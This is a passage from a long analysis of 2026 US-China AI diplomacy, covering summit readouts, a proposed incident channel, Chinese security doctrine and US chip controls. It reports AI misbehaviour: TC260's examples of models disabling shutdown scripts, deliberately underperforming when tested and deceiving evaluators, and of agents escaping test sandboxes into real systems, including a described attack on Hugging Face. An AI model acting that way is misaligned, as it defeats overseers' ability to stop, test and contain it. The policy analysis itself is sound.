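| Arms control with Russia | Trump called for three-way negotiations | Nothing in the list of outcomes |
| Taiwan | Nothing | In the foreign ministry's readout |

Only the dialogue and the incident channel appear in both governments' accounts. The wording of those two items is so similar that officials probably drafted it together. Both governments wrote that the dialogue would "exchange views" on risks and benefits. Both also recalled that the two countries had "fought side by side to win the war" as allies.

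Washington reported an agreement on the name "super intelligence", but Chinese officials have not put it into practice. Trump prefers the name because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", The Korea Times reported. The Chinese government kept using its ordinary term in the list of outcomes, its foreign minister's briefing and its account of the Shenzhen meeting. Xi may have agreed out of politeness, or may have thought the request was about the English term.

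Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave the fullest Chinese account of the AI discussions in Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). According to Wang, the presidents said that the two countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other". That reads like a complaint about American chip controls, which the White House would be very unlikely to publish. Wang's other point, about jointly preventing "the misuse and abuse of AI", is much closer to what Bessent had promised in May. The White House did not report this point, although doing so would not have been embarrassing, so a subject's absence from one side's account is poor evidence that the two sides disagreed about it.

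The military memorandum is a similar case, missing from the American fact sheet although CBS News attributed the plan to speed up work on military crisis communications to both governments. Taiwan is different because the Americans had an obvious reason not to mention it. Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026) noted the contrast with the Chinese readout on the day both texts came out.

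CBS News found no major breakthrough in the results, although the analysts it cited valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from growing. The two governments had made small but real progress on AI since May. A dialogue that only China had announced now appeared in an American document, and both governments had promised to build a channel. The September texts leave open how that channel might work.

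### Shenzhen, November

Bessent raised expectations for the third meeting in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This was a new subject, since the September agreements concerned talks and incidents and committed neither government to anything on what developers do before releasing a model.

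Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". At the Asia-Pacific leaders' gathering in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, VOA reported. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that people had to watch it.

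The presidents met on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. Xi had broken with long-standing practice to greet Trump at the airport, and their talks extended into an unplanned lunch, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. According to the Chinese readout, both sides promised an action plan for their relationship and more cooperation on AI and drug control.

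The account that Global Times (2026) took from Xinhua records Xi's call for AI to stay under human control only as his own proposal. It quotes Trump's assurance that the United States does not support independence for Taiwan, but includes no reply from him on human control of AI.

In the absence of a White House readout, the American version came from what Bessent and Trump told journalists on 20 November.

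#### Bessent's statement on military AI

In his CNBC interview, Bessent called the agreement on military AI one of the main achievements of the trip. The Straits Times quoted him giving three different rules. He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and finally that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

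The first of these rules would stop a drone from picking its own target, while the last would let a general approve an offensive in the morning and leave every later choice of target to software. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asked whether approving the whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike. The American government had not explained this.

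VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any of the written statements from the talks. Centrum.cz noted that the Chinese foreign ministry wrote about human control of AI but did not name any limits on military systems. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it.

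Two explanations fit these facts. The presidents may have discussed weapons directly, and China may not have wanted to publish a promise that would bind its armed forces. Or Xi may have made his usual general remark about human control, which Bessent then described in military terms for an American audience. Bessent's detail about autonomy favours the first explanation. But he gave three versions in one interview, which favours the second, since negotiators who have agreed on a rule normally repeat its wording.

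The Lima statement of 2024 covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing. The Shenzhen understanding extends to conventional warfare but rests on a television interview. A Chinese officer who wanted to know what Xi had promised in Shenzhen would find only a general remark about human control.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to decide and act faster than an opponent. Liao supported keeping certain decisions in human hands, but warned that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure would come to rely on whatever the machine recommended. A human would then be involved in every decision but decide very little. Liao also thought that experts lacked concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start a war or make one worse, and that they should work these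 out before such an error occurred.

#### "Joint guardrails"

Trump made his own announcement the same day in the White House briefing room. He said that Xi also liked the term "super intelligence", then added, "Problem is, it may be too super." He said he and Xi had therefore agreed to set up "some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ.

Two months earlier, Trump had wanted to leave AI as it was, with the Department of Justice as the only guardrail. KJZZ described the announcement as a new move and noted that technology outages had recently led Trump to replace the White House cyber director. Voters of both parties had also used the midterm elections to oppose unlimited growth in data centres. Any of this might have influenced him, but he gave no reason beyond the joke about the name.

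Trump's new position is easier to reconcile with his speech to the Asia-Pacific leaders than it first appears. He had rejected global rules, and he then announced an arrangement between two governments. His phrase "the two of us" leaves out the United Nations and everyone else.

It is much harder to tell what the guardrails are. Trump may have been loosely describing Bessent's rule on military operations, in which case there was one agreement in Shenzhen, not two. He may also have meant the exchange on testing models that Bessent had announced on 10 November, or something officials had not yet devised. None of the American statements defines "guardrail", "major" or "involved", so it is unclear what would count as a violation.

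#### The meeting with Putin

After their lunch, Trump and Xi joined President Vladimir Putin. It was the first meeting of the three countries' leaders in this format, and it followed Trump's call in September for three-way arms control negotiations. KJZZ reported that the meeting's only result was an agreement to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

The three also issued their joint declaration against nuclear war, whose central sentence Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on in 1985. Trump and Xi were therefore willing to put their names to a joint text that day, so a general dislike of joint texts cannot explain why they published none on AI. More likely, their officials had no agreed wording on AI to give them. The Lima statement was the obvious candidate, since it concerns both nuclear weapons and AI, but the published accounts of the three-way meeting do not suggest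 that anyone proposed repeating it.

### The November dialogue and the Miami summit

Both governments had promised in September that officials would hold another exchange on AI, but their plans for it only partly overlapped. An article by a Chinese state-media account, carried in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, reported that time had been very short in September and that the governments planned to discuss specifics in November. The first topic it listed was a common scale of risk. The two sides would have to decide which situations count as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. The second topic was incident reporting, and the third was a wider discussion in which more countries would have a say.

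Bessent's list for the same dialogue included the incident channel, the testing of models before release and human judgment. Only the channel is clearly on both sides' lists. China's wish to involve other countries is also hard to reconcile with Trump's "two of us". On testing, Gilad Abiri's commentary for Chinese readers in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), made an argument close to Bessent's. Abiri wrote that a reporting system starts to work only after something has gone wrong, and thought the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

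UDN reported that the two sides had scheduled the session for 27 November, again under the trade mechanism, and that their teams had held several rounds of preparation on the agenda and participants. On 24 November, Caixin still described the session as due that month.

It is unclear whether the session took place. No account of it had clearly emerged by early December, and there is no public list of actual or planned attendees. He Lifeng and Bessent would have been the natural leaders, as they had been in September.

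The silence is some evidence that the meeting did not take place, because the Chinese commerce ministry usually reports such meetings quickly. It announced the September dialogue within days. When the new trade board met by video on 13 November, the ministry described the talks as "frank, in-depth and constructive", although Fakti.bg noted that it announced no new decisions. Officials might still have met quietly, or they might have postponed the session because of the dispute over chips.

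The Korea Times took "the next exchange", the American wording of the promise, to mean the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. On that reading, the United States kept its promise on 19 November, when Xi raised AI safety with Trump. Chinese officials, however, were clearly planning a separate session. The two governments could therefore disagree about whether the dialogue had met its deadline, and each could cite its own text.

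The presidents could next meet at the Group of 20 summit, which the United States is hosting in Miami in December. Both governments said in September that Xi intended to attend. Their published statements from Washington and Shenzhen include no plan for AI in Miami, whether a text, a session or a deadline for the guardrails.

Trade will probably take up most of the time there. The two countries' truce expires in January, and China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures against the new chip controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Xi's team needed to "negotiate night and day" before Miami to stop further controls. Those negotiators would largely be the same people responsible for the AI dialogue.

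### Checking readouts against later events

Governments write readouts for an audience, and nobody outside the room can check them against a transcript. Readers can, however, compare the two governments' documents on the three summits. Only some of the claims that one government made on its own later appeared in the other's documents.

| Claim | First made by | What the other government did |
|---|---|---|
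| The countries will hold an AI dialogue | China, May | White House confirmed it in September |
| Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon | White House, May | In September China called on Iran to keep its commitment not to develop one |
| Shared goal of a North Korea without nuclear weapons | White House, May | Chinese statements did not affirm it |
| Trade truce extended until January | Bessent, September | China listed an extension three days later, without an end date |
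| Leaders will say "super intelligence" | White House, September | China kept its own term |
| Humans must be involved in military decisions | Bessent, November | Xi called for human control of AI in general |

Six cases are too few for a statistical argument, but they help in judging the last one. Bessent's earlier claims held up fairly well. China confirmed the truce extension, and the incident warnings he mentioned on 20 September were in both governments' texts by the end of that week. He was also negotiating directly with the Chinese side, so it is reasonable to believe that Xi and Trump talked about humans and military AI, and that Xi did not object.

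The table also suggests how China might word the claim if it ever confirmed it. On Iran, the American version was a flat prohibition, while the Chinese version was a reminder of a commitment Iran had already made. A Chinese text on military AI might likewise refer to "human control" as a principle and omit the part about operations. The difference would matter to anyone who later accused China of breaking the agreement.

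Readouts are better evidence of what governments are willing to say than of what they have settled. When both sides publish the same words, as they did on the AI dialogue and the incident channel, officials very likely negotiated them. A subject can be missing from one side's readout for several reasons. The White House left AI out of its May readout and then set up a dialogue on it, and it left Taiwan out of its September readout although Taiwan was on China's agenda.

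Both governments wrote in their readouts that an exchange on AI would follow by November, in some of the most closely matched language of the year. An outsider cannot confirm from the readouts that it took place, and would need a date, a list of delegates or a statement from one of the ministries.

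## How China's government describes the danger

At the Washington and Shenzhen summits, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, but neither government has published a definition of that phrase. Chinese officials write about AI in much more detail for domestic readers. Most of these texts begin with the safety of Communist Party rule. Since 2024, some have also described AI escaping its operators' control, though specialists disagree about how seriously the leadership takes that danger.

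### Political security first

Xi introduced his "holistic national security concept" on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of a new Party commission on national security. He listed eleven fields of security, including culture, technology, information and the environment. The concept's stated purpose is the security of the people. It treats political security as the root, with economic, military, cultural and social security in supporting roles. The National Security Law of 2015 repeats this structure.

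Political security means the safety of the Party's rule and of the political system. Ideological security means protecting official beliefs and values against rival ideas. The two are closely linked, partly because Party theorists blame the Soviet collapse on a loss of belief. In the doctrine, the people's security and the Party's security cannot conflict, since the Party claims to rule on the people's behalf. An outsider can easily think of conflicts, such as a chemical leak after which residents may want accurate information while the local government wants calm. An official could infer from the ranking that calm probably takes priority.

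AI entered this system in stages. In October 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top policy body, to study and prevent AI's potential risks. A June 2026 essay in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, quoted that instruction and called AI a "key variable" for national security. Official lists of security fields have grown to about twenty, and AI now has its own entry. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, includes an article on AI for the first time and requires cybersecurity work to follow both the Party's leadership and the holistic concept, according to the legal scholar Zhang Linghan.

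The doctrine also treats technological weakness as a danger. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi wanted AI to develop in a safe and fair direction but also stressed self-reliance and practical applications, according to China Daily's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). A Chinese official can therefore call slow progress a security problem, which makes proposals to slow down hard to defend inside the system.

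Xi promoted the same priorities abroad in October 2023 with a proposal that the cyberspace regulator published in English as 中国网信网's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The Initiative urges cooperation against shared risks. It also extends political security to relations between states by opposing the use of a lead in AI to manipulate opinion, spread false information or interfere in another country's politics and social system.

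### Rules on AI-made content

In July 2023, the regulator and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services, China's main rules for chatbots. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate material that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. Later, the same article bans discrimination and requires providers to respect copyright and privacy.

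A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also register its algorithm with the regulator and pass a security assessment. In February 2024 TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published detailed requirements for the assessment. A company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and the first group listed is content that violates core socialist values. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. Another 500 or more cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of these. Without this limit, a company could pass with a chatbot that refused every question about China.

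Since September 2025, providers have had to put a visible or audible label on AI-made content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Rules for chatbots that imitate a human companion took effect in July 2026, according to a Chinese industry bulletin.

These rules serve more than one purpose, since labels that expose fake videos of Party leaders also expose scams, such as a fake video of someone's daughter asking for money. Still, the order of the duties and the content of the tests suggest that political speech was the regulators' first concern. The rules also burden Chinese companies, which must build the question banks, filter training data and wait for approval while American competitors release models.

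The duty to register depends on a service's influence over the public, so a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory falls outside the 2023 measures, however capable it is. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested at the time, and a Chinese company could have the same kind of accident with a model it never had to register.

### Three editions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

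TC260 has dealt with that kind of accident in a different document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has reissued every September since 2024 under the regulator's guidance. The framework sorts risks into types and recommends technical and administrative responses to each. It is guidance for companies and officials and carries no penalties of its own. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traced the passages on loss of control in the first two editions.

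| Edition | What TC260 wrote about loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control |
| 2.0, September 2025 | A sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first; "preventing loss of control" becomes a governing principle |
| 3.0, September 2026 | The principle remains; AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, and some models have resisted shutdown or deceived testers |

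The first two editions described loss of control as a possibility that nobody could rule out. TC260 added other risks in 2025, when China Daily (2025) also reported warnings about falling demand for labour and the electricity, land and water that data centres use. According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the regulator's website that year explained the new principle as a guard against threats to human survival.

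TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further by saying in its preface that models have already begun to optimise and improve themselves. It says people should watch whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed human foresight and control. The framework also lists "behaviour that departs from expectations" among the safety risks of models. To finish a task, a model may acquire permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

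A boxed passage gives examples from industry reports. Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, and changed or disabled the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. In the third example, models trying to improve a test score broke out of their isolated environment and entered real systems. TC260 names no company, but the last example closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face. The committee also warns, in its section on cybersecurity, that an agent with a legitimate goal might start a cyberattack that nobody ordered.

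American safety researchers have studied most of these behaviours, but they would find other parts of the same document less familiar. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary, points out that TC260 also includes threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and the loss of cultural diversity. The committee also classifies export controls as a risk inherent to AI, arguing that some countries use them to cut off the supply of chips and software.

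TC260 is more balanced on open and closed models. It writes that developers of closed models set the safety rules alone and that outsiders can hardly audit these models. It also says that users of open models can strip out the safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. Chinese companies release many of the leading open models, so the committee was criticising an approach its own industry depends on.

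The 2026 edition still strongly favours development. Its opening principles make innovation the "first priority" but also call for research on shared rules against catastrophic risks. Whether these aims conflict depends on what the rules would require. A company can build faster and still install a reliable off-switch, but if the danger is the speed itself, TC260 calls only for attention and vigilance.

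Binding rules have started to follow, at least for AI agents. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told the outlet it would be the first such standard in the world.

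### Chen Yixin's six risks

The day before TC260 released its third edition, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a long article on AI in the cyberspace regulator's magazine. Chen's ministry catches foreign spies and watches for threats to the Party, and its ministers rarely write about a technology in such detail. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, described the article as one of Beijing's clearest accounts of the dangers of AI.

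Chen begins by affirming his loyalty to Xi's ideas. In this opening, which Caixin reproduced, he calls AI a new arena for strategic competition between great powers and says officials must "unwaveringly" apply the holistic national security concept. He then sets out eight points from Xi's statements on AI before turning to the risks. The first is that AI is a strategic technology, and the second is that innovation is the main driving force and security the baseline, in the translation by Cowhig, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026).

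Chen names six, which the finance site JRJ reprinted in his own words. The first is political security. Chen says more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026. He accuses "hostile forces" and people with "ulterior motives" of using deepfakes, generated text and images, and networks of automated accounts to mass-produce political rumours, spread harmful information and stir up antagonism. He regards this as a war over public opinion that directly threatens "我政治安全、制度安全、意识形态安全", meaning China's political, institutional and ideological security.

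In this passage, Chen presents AI as a cheap and powerful tool that is dangerous because of the people who use it. He does not describe a system acting on its own. He mentions no particular rumour or foreign campaign, so it is unclear whether he was responding to an event or restating a principle. The phrase "harmful information" is broad enough to include accurate reports that embarrass the Party.

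The American models appear under the second risk, cyberattack. Chen cites Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that hacking has entered a new stage, with flaws discovered on an industrial scale and AI fighting AI. He says the serious danger to "critical information infrastructure" comes from "some countries and organisations" that can now find flaws in bulk and link them into an attack. He does not accuse the American government or either company of attacking China. Several news reports shortened his argument to a claim that the two models threaten Chinese infrastructure.

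The third risk is espionage, including leaks by Chinese users who put sensitive material into foreign AI products. Chen also criticises the "lobster", a nickname for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became a craze in China in early 2026, because outsiders could take control of a user's device through it. The fourth risk is that "relevant countries" use entity lists, technology controls and closed-source products to keep others behind. Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* interprets this as criticism of the United States, which Chen does not name. The fifth is that law and ethics lag behind the technology. The sixth is that AI is changing warfare, and Chen cites the American and Israeli war with Iran as an example.

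Chen's six risks do not include AI escaping human control. He comes closest under the fifth, where he writes that automated decisions make it hard to assign responsibility. Yet one day later TC260 published pages on runaway agents, and the regulator that runs the magazine Chen wrote for had guided the committee's work. A division of labour explains the difference better than a disagreement does, because a security minister's job is to look for enemies, while a technical committee's is to look for faults.

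Chen's remedies also fit his office. Zaobao reported that he starts with the Party's overall leadership, then calls for a national platform for AI supervision, early warnings, research on chips and software, and faster legislation. In terms of securitization theory, he had the authority to declare a threat and named Party rule among the things threatened, but he mostly asked for stronger versions of ordinary government work.

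China Daily, the state newspaper, published a milder English article for foreign readers, *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), about a week before Xi arrived in Washington. It keeps the sentence on political, institutional and ideological security but leaves out the names Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber and the reference to Iran. The omitted details would have annoyed the host of the coming summit, though the editors may simply have wanted a shorter text.

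### Xi in Shanghai and the Qiushi essay

Xi made his fullest statement on the danger in July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He said governments should pay close attention to AI's "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks and that AI should "always remain under human control", The Straits Times reported. He also objected to stretching the concept of national security, according to Business Standard. This was a complaint about American technology controls, but Xi's own national security doctrine is also broad, covering some twenty fields.

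"Intrinsic" and "derivative" are technical terms from the framework. Intrinsic risks come from flaws in models, data and computing equipment. Derivative risks are AI's effects on society, which TC260 says include escape from human control. So Xi was using terms that, in the framework, cover loss of control, although a listener who did not know the framework would have heard only a general call for caution.

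Officials quickly repeated the speech's phrases. A Xinhua commentary two days later was titled "strengthen risk awareness, ensure safety and controllability", and in September TC260 adopted the same words as its guiding principle. On 15 September a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China took "inherent and secondary risks" seriously and wanted safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). These statements show that Xi's words set the terms in which the whole government now discusses the subject. They are poor evidence that several officials reached the same judgment, because officials are expected to repeat the leader's phrases.

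In November Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). According to the essay, the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself beyond human understanding, could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought no equally authoritative outlet had used stronger language about existential risk.

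The idea was not new in Chinese official writing. The 2025 commentary on the regulator's website had already mentioned human survival, and so does the list of dangers in the first principle of TC260's 2026 edition. The November essay in Qiushi brought the idea to a different readership, because Party officials throughout the country read Qiushi to learn how to think about policy, whereas engineers and compliance staff read a standards committee's framework. The essay does not have the force of a Central Committee decision and does not require anyone to change a model.

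### The dispute over these texts

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks political and social risks still dominate Chinese officials' concerns. Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that they worry about deepfakes of leaders, chatbots that give the "wrong" answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, emotional dependence on chatbots, and a mass movement strong enough to bring down the Party. China's regulations mostly target such risks.

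Chan also offers a reason why extinction gets less attention in China. American companies fear that AI might soon improve itself in a loop that people cannot follow. Chinese companies are also working on self-improving AI, but they have less computing power and believe the danger is a long way off. Policymakers seem to agree. Similarly, Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "also feel the risks", according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*.

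In September, before the Qiushi essay, Chan acknowledged "some, limited signs" of change. He pointed to growing fear of AI-assisted cyberattacks and wide state media coverage of American models that had broken out of their tests. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, called for particular vigilance about models that leave their sandboxes and attack real systems, Outlook India reported.

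Sheehan gives the change more weight, but he does not think that Chinese leaders see AI as Silicon Valley does. He told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Americans fit every new result into a story about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all fields. He said China's leaders treat AI as something that improves many industries and judge each piece of evidence "without the conclusion in mind". On this account, serious incidents like those of 2026, including the one involving Hugging Face, can increase officials' concern even if they have no theory of runaway AI.

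Chan and Sheehan disagree less than they first appear to, because Chan is mainly describing existing rules, most of which date from before 2026, and Sheehan is describing the direction of recent texts. Over the next few years, though, Chan would expect further rules to mostly concern speech and social order, with cybersecurity added, while Sheehan would expect some to restrict what developers may do with their strongest models before anyone outside the company has used them.

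Their picture of China also depends on how far behind its companies are. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese firms are more serious about AGI and self-improvement than most people believe and expect to copy American solutions to the safety problems. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to arrive slowly, through robots learning from the physical world. Officials who listen to those scientists would have good reason to feel less urgency. But in August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 escaped a testing sandbox, so Chinese regulators can no longer treat such escapes as an American problem.

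A third group of readers interprets these statements as diplomacy. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, read Chen's article as a red line drawn before the September talks. Gao said Beijing was approaching AI safety as a contest and would not give up political security for an international agreement, according to 世界新聞網's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*, which cites The New York Times. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Korea Times that the 2026 framework was also published in English and was "clearly aimed" at Western audiences.

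The publication history weakens the second of these points. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), from a European standards project in China, reproduces an English text that TC260 supplied for the first edition, two years before the Washington summit. The committee has released every edition in September, so the summit does not explain the third edition's date. Chinese officials probably want foreigners to read the framework, but they wanted that in 2024 too, and they wrote the passages on shutdown and deception in Chinese for domestic developers.

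Gao's reading is harder to dismiss. Chen's article came out eleven days before Xi met Trump, and Gao's description matches what Chen wrote about hostile forces and foreign technology. But Bloomberg saw no sign that Chen had timed the article to coincide with the American calls to slow down, which appeared the same weekend. The magazine is also a strange place to send Washington a message, since its readers are Chinese internet regulators. Gao thought Chen was addressing Chinese companies as well, and that seems more likely to have been Chen's main purpose.

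### "Human control" in Beijing and Washington

The officials who agreed to "human control" at the summits share a narrow understanding of the term. If an agent disabled its own shutdown script or broke into a hospital's network without orders, both governments would say people had lost control. Tse told Outlook India that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". TC260's examples of resistance and deception support this.

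The meanings of control differ over which humans should have it. The May policy on agents leaves the final decision to the user, whereas in Chen's article the Party leads, and an AI system that accurately answers a citizen's question about Tiananmen Square is a threat even though it did what the user wanted. American politicians argue about bias in chatbots, but they would be unlikely to call such an answer a loss of control. OhmyNews describes loss of control as technology escaping people in the American debate and escaping the order of state and society in the Chinese one.

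Chinese officials describe the danger in ambiguous terms. They ask for AI that is *anquan kekong*, safe and controllable, and use the related phrase *zizhu kekong*, independently controllable, for chips and software that foreigners cannot cut off. A minister who promises "controllable" AI may be promising a reliable off-switch, a compliant chatbot or a domestic supply of processors. *Anquan* is also ambiguous because it can mean either safety or security.

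Concern for political security might even make Chinese leaders more afraid of runaway AI than American leaders are. A party that wants no rival centre of power has good reason to fear a system that no one controls, and Thorbecke argues that Xi's interest in order gives the two countries an opening for cooperation. But a powerful model that obeyed the Party perfectly would pass every Chinese test of human control, and the American government would see it as one of the gravest dangers. A shared rule against loss of control would not address that fear.

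### How far the texts reveal belief

Officials write for superiors, rivals, companies and foreigners, so an article in a Party journal may reflect what is safe to write more than what its writer expects to happen. The content rules are strong evidence that the leadership takes political security seriously, because regulators have enforced them for years even though they burden an industry the leadership wants to grow. Xi's calls for human control are weaker evidence, because they require no sacrifice and he has made them mostly in front of foreigners.

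TC260 has revised its framework's account of loss of control twice since 2024 and made it more specific each time, which it would not have needed to do for appearances alone. Its members had evidently read the technical reports. But specialists can be worried without the Politburo being worried, and Xi's use of the committee's terms in Shanghai is the best public sign that the concern has reached senior leaders. No official text gives a probability of disaster or names a capability that Chinese companies should not build.

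The lack of a public warning is also weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. They do not normally speculate in public about catastrophes that their own policies might cause, and the Party's commitment to AI in every industry gives officials a reason to keep such doubts private. American officials and researchers can resign and give interviews, as an Anthropic researcher did in September, but a Chinese regulator who did so would risk much more. Outsiders may therefore underestimate how much Chinese officials privately fear AI, and may also overestimate the sincerity of their public statements.

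The mandatory standard for agents should be better evidence of how the government sees the danger than more speeches. If the final text applies only to products that reach the public, it will extend the 2023 approach to a new kind of software. Requirements for tests inside company laboratories, with a duty to report escapes, would cover the situation in which the OpenAI agents escaped, but would slow Chinese developers, who are trying hard to save time.

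## How the United States government describes the danger

American officials writing about the dangers of AI have usually begun with China and the fear that it will build stronger AI than the United States, whereas Chinese officials begin with the safety of Communist Party rule. In 2026 some American officials also began to treat American companies' own models as a danger, though they have done much less about these than about China.

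### Where the race came from

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race began with that plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, and companies soon found the idea useful. Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up, but one official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, answering senators' questions about a data scandal at Facebook, warned that America would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted technologies such as facial recognition.

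The race entered official policy through the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. In 2021 the commission recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. People who had worked for the commission or for like-minded research institutes then joined the Biden administration, and some helped design the chip controls of 2022.

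After ChatGPT appeared, Biden's advisers increasingly believed that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. Together, these beliefs imply that even a lead of a few months is worth almost any sacrifice.

The Trump administration still described AI as a race but disagreed about what winning meant. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, thought the United States would win if the world ran on American technology. Trying to reach AGI first and trying to dominate the market lead to opposite policies on chips. Under the first goal, a Chinese company with American chips is a danger, while under the second it is a customer that might otherwise learn to build its own chips.

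Transformer argues that the race story rests largely on misconceptions about China. Companies profited from the story, but that does not make it false, and China set the 2030 goal itself. Beijing's later conduct is more persuasive evidence for Transformer's argument. China's main national plan for AI does not mention AGI, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power into a single project, as a state effort to build AGI would require. However, some Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, and the government could join them later.

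### Chip export controls

The most important measure that the government has justified by citing the race is the export controls run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Because the most advanced AI chips depend on American technology, the government can require a licence even when a company in another country makes or resells them.

| Date | Measure | What it restricted |
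|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls | Sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them |
| October 2023 | Wider controls | More types of chip, and chips bound for Chinese-owned companies in other countries |
| December 2024 | Memory and equipment rules | The fast memory that AI chips need, and more chipmaking machines |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Chip exports worldwide; the government never enforced it |
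| April 2025 | H20 ban | A chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier rules |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres |

The official purpose of the controls broadened as the list grew. BIS said its 2022 and 2023 rules were meant to keep China from getting chips "critical for military advantage". The law firm Squire Patton Boggs described the December 2024 rules as an attempt to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry. A rival could try to answer a military worry with promises about its army, but it has nothing comparable to offer a government that objects to its progress in AI as such.

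Critics and supporters of the controls agree that chips matter a great deal. Tarun Chhabra (2025), a technology adviser in the Biden White House who later joined Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He thought Biden had acted too slowly.

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that US export controls cost chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars, provoked China into restricting rare earths, and ruled out any international safety regime. It also warns that if the US and Chinese governments each believe the first to reach AGI will dominate the other, the one that thinks it is losing might attack data centres or move against Taiwan.

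The claim about a safety regime now looks too strong, since the two governments opened an AI dialogue in September 2026 while the controls were still in force. But the controls may be losing some of their effect. According to a Bloomberg report in Mint, Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was developing its own.

### The distillation warning

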